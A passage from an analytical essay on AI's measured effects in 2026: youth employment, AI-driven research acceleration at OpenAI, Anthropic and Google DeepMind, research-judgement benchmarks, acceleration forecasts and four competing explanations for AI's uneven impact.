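*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A Canadian government study found little sign of such an effect. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). So AI may well be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not visibly changed the economy as a whole.

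### Inside the AI companies

If human-level AI speeds up any field, it should be AI research. AI companies have the best models before anyone else, their staff know how to use them, and most of the work happens on computers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. For every day that a person in OpenAI's research organisation worked, AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

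In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help and called AI's abilities a "jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

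Agents' odds of success roughly tripled in seven months. For IQ questions, one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3.7, so this would be an improvement of about 12 to 15 IQ points. The comparison is loose because the tasks people give agents may also have changed. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users.

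*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days.

Anthropic's code output has clearly grown more than its rate of progress. In October, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But Anthropic also estimated, relying on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

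Google DeepMind measured no significant speed-up in its October report, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, except for one model that scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

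The report is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but both could be true. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain its rate of progress, and AI research may be getting harder too. If so, a steady trend could depend on more and more help from AI.

The models don't seem to have learned which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. Experts can be wrong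 about which proposals are good, but people's estimated agreement with them shows that their judgements follow some pattern that the models miss.

### An arrival that few people noticed

Smith's essay, written before the Riemann proof, discusses the view that superintelligence is already here and has turned out to be rather ordinary. Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who proposes talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. Sosin expects most people to choose the machine, yet he calls the result "incremental". The writer Ruxandra Teslo describes the same surprise at how little has changed, and blames governance and other frictions that slow the use of AI.

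Sosin has a different explanation. He thinks we know only scattered facts, and that intelligence fills the gaps between them. Where the gaps follow regular patterns and answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and most administration, he thinks intelligence can be almost godlike. But in his view most of what matters comes from complex systems, where a better reasoner still has to wait for new facts.

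His account fits the year's mathematics well, and the proofs in November make it more plausible. His test is less convincing, because an hour of conversation shows how well someone talks but little about what they could achieve with a month and a good problem. Nobody would have learned from such a conversation that Claude could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Smith gives three reasons to expect large gains from AI even if it never becomes much cleverer than people. The first is that companies can add AI workers by spending their profits on chips and robots, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling.

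The second concerns know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip factories that are so smooth that the highest bump would be a millimetre if the mirror were the size of Germany. No single employee could explain how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Refining rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, depends on similar tricks, which Chinese companies have built up over four decades. Smith imagines American refiners using smart glasses and sensors to record everything their workers do. An AI could then help the refiners catch up much sooner by repeatedly suggesting small changes and checking which ones work.

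The third is that AI may be able to use patterns that are too complicated for people to state, as the patterns of language are. Smith suggests economies and plasma, the hot gas in fusion reactors, as possible examples.

These gains come from copies, speed and memory and don't require better judgement than a person's, so Smith's argument supports the idea that a human-level AI could transform an economy. But the refiners would still have to process each batch of ore before the AI could learn whether a change had helped. Smith's third reason is the most speculative, because nobody knows whether economies have such patterns or are unpredictable.

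### Forecasts of rapid acceleration

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, by contrast thinks the large effects are close. It wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. All the forecasters who wrote the update now agree on this, though previously even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would happen before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

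Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning of the same kind. He argues, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making AI better.

He is right that developers can measure whether a new training method works, but such tests are much slower and noisier than a Lean check, which is probably one reason the models in Epoch AI's research test failed. The forecast also depends on the figures that are hardest to interpret, since the companies' own measurements range from a large increase in activity to no significant increase in progress.

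### Four explanations

Why has AI done so much in mathematics and so little elsewhere? Four explanations are common, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts for the next few years |
|---|---|
| **Bottlenecks:** slow steps such as experiments, approvals and repairs hold back the rest | Mathematics and software move further ahead, and queues of untested ideas and unfixed flaws grow |
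| **Ceilings:** on many tasks, people are already close to the best possible | Better models stop improving at forecasting and persuasion, at about the level of the best people |
| **Jagged ability:** AI still lacks a few skills that most jobs need | Little changes until the missing skills arrive, and then whole jobs change quickly |
| **Slow adoption:** people and companies have not yet learned to use what exists | Effects keep growing for years, even if the models stop improving |

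Strong evidence supports the bottleneck explanation. Bottlenecks explain why developers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that AI found, and why many scientists who save time with AI have a longer list of hypotheses to test. They also explain why mathematics came first, since a proof doesn't need a laboratory. But they can't explain why agents fail at three quarters of OpenAI's tasks that involve writing code to serve its models, because those agents got the work wrong rather than being held up.

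Performance ceilings can't be the general explanation, because mathematicians turned out to be nowhere near one. They also can't explain why AI fails at tasks that people do better, such as choosing between research proposals. They remain plausible for political forecasting, where the best AI systems have only matched professionals. If much better models still only match the professional forecasters in 2028, this explanation will look much stronger. The evidence on persuasion is mixed, because AI beat human experts, but apparently by writing more and faster rather than by arguing better.

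Jagged ability fits the failures best. It also suggests that steady improvement could have sudden effects. Suppose a project has five independent tasks, an agent completes each one 46% of the time, and a single failure ruins the project. The agent would finish only 2% of projects without help. At 90% per task, it would finish 59%. An employer who had seen hardly any benefit could then hand over most projects within a year or two. But some weaknesses aren't shrinking, which is evidence against such a rapid change. The newer models were much better than the old ones at mathematics but no better at judging research.

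Slow adoption must partly explain why AI has had a limited effect on the wider economy. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the Hirsch result, and few companies could have reorganised themselves around agents that were half as reliable in the spring. But slow adoption can't be the main obstacle at the AI companies. Their researchers use the newest models every day, and Google DeepMind still found no significant speed-up.

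That leaves two main possible limits on AI research, a shortage of computing power for experiments and the models' weak judgement about which experiments to run. These would be hard to tell apart from outside, because poor judgement also wastes computing power. The difference matters because a company can't quickly build ten times as many data centres, but a new model with better judgement could arrive at any time. If models begin to match experts on tests like TASTE and research still doesn't speed up, computing power is the more likely limit, and the AI Futures Project's dates are probably too early.
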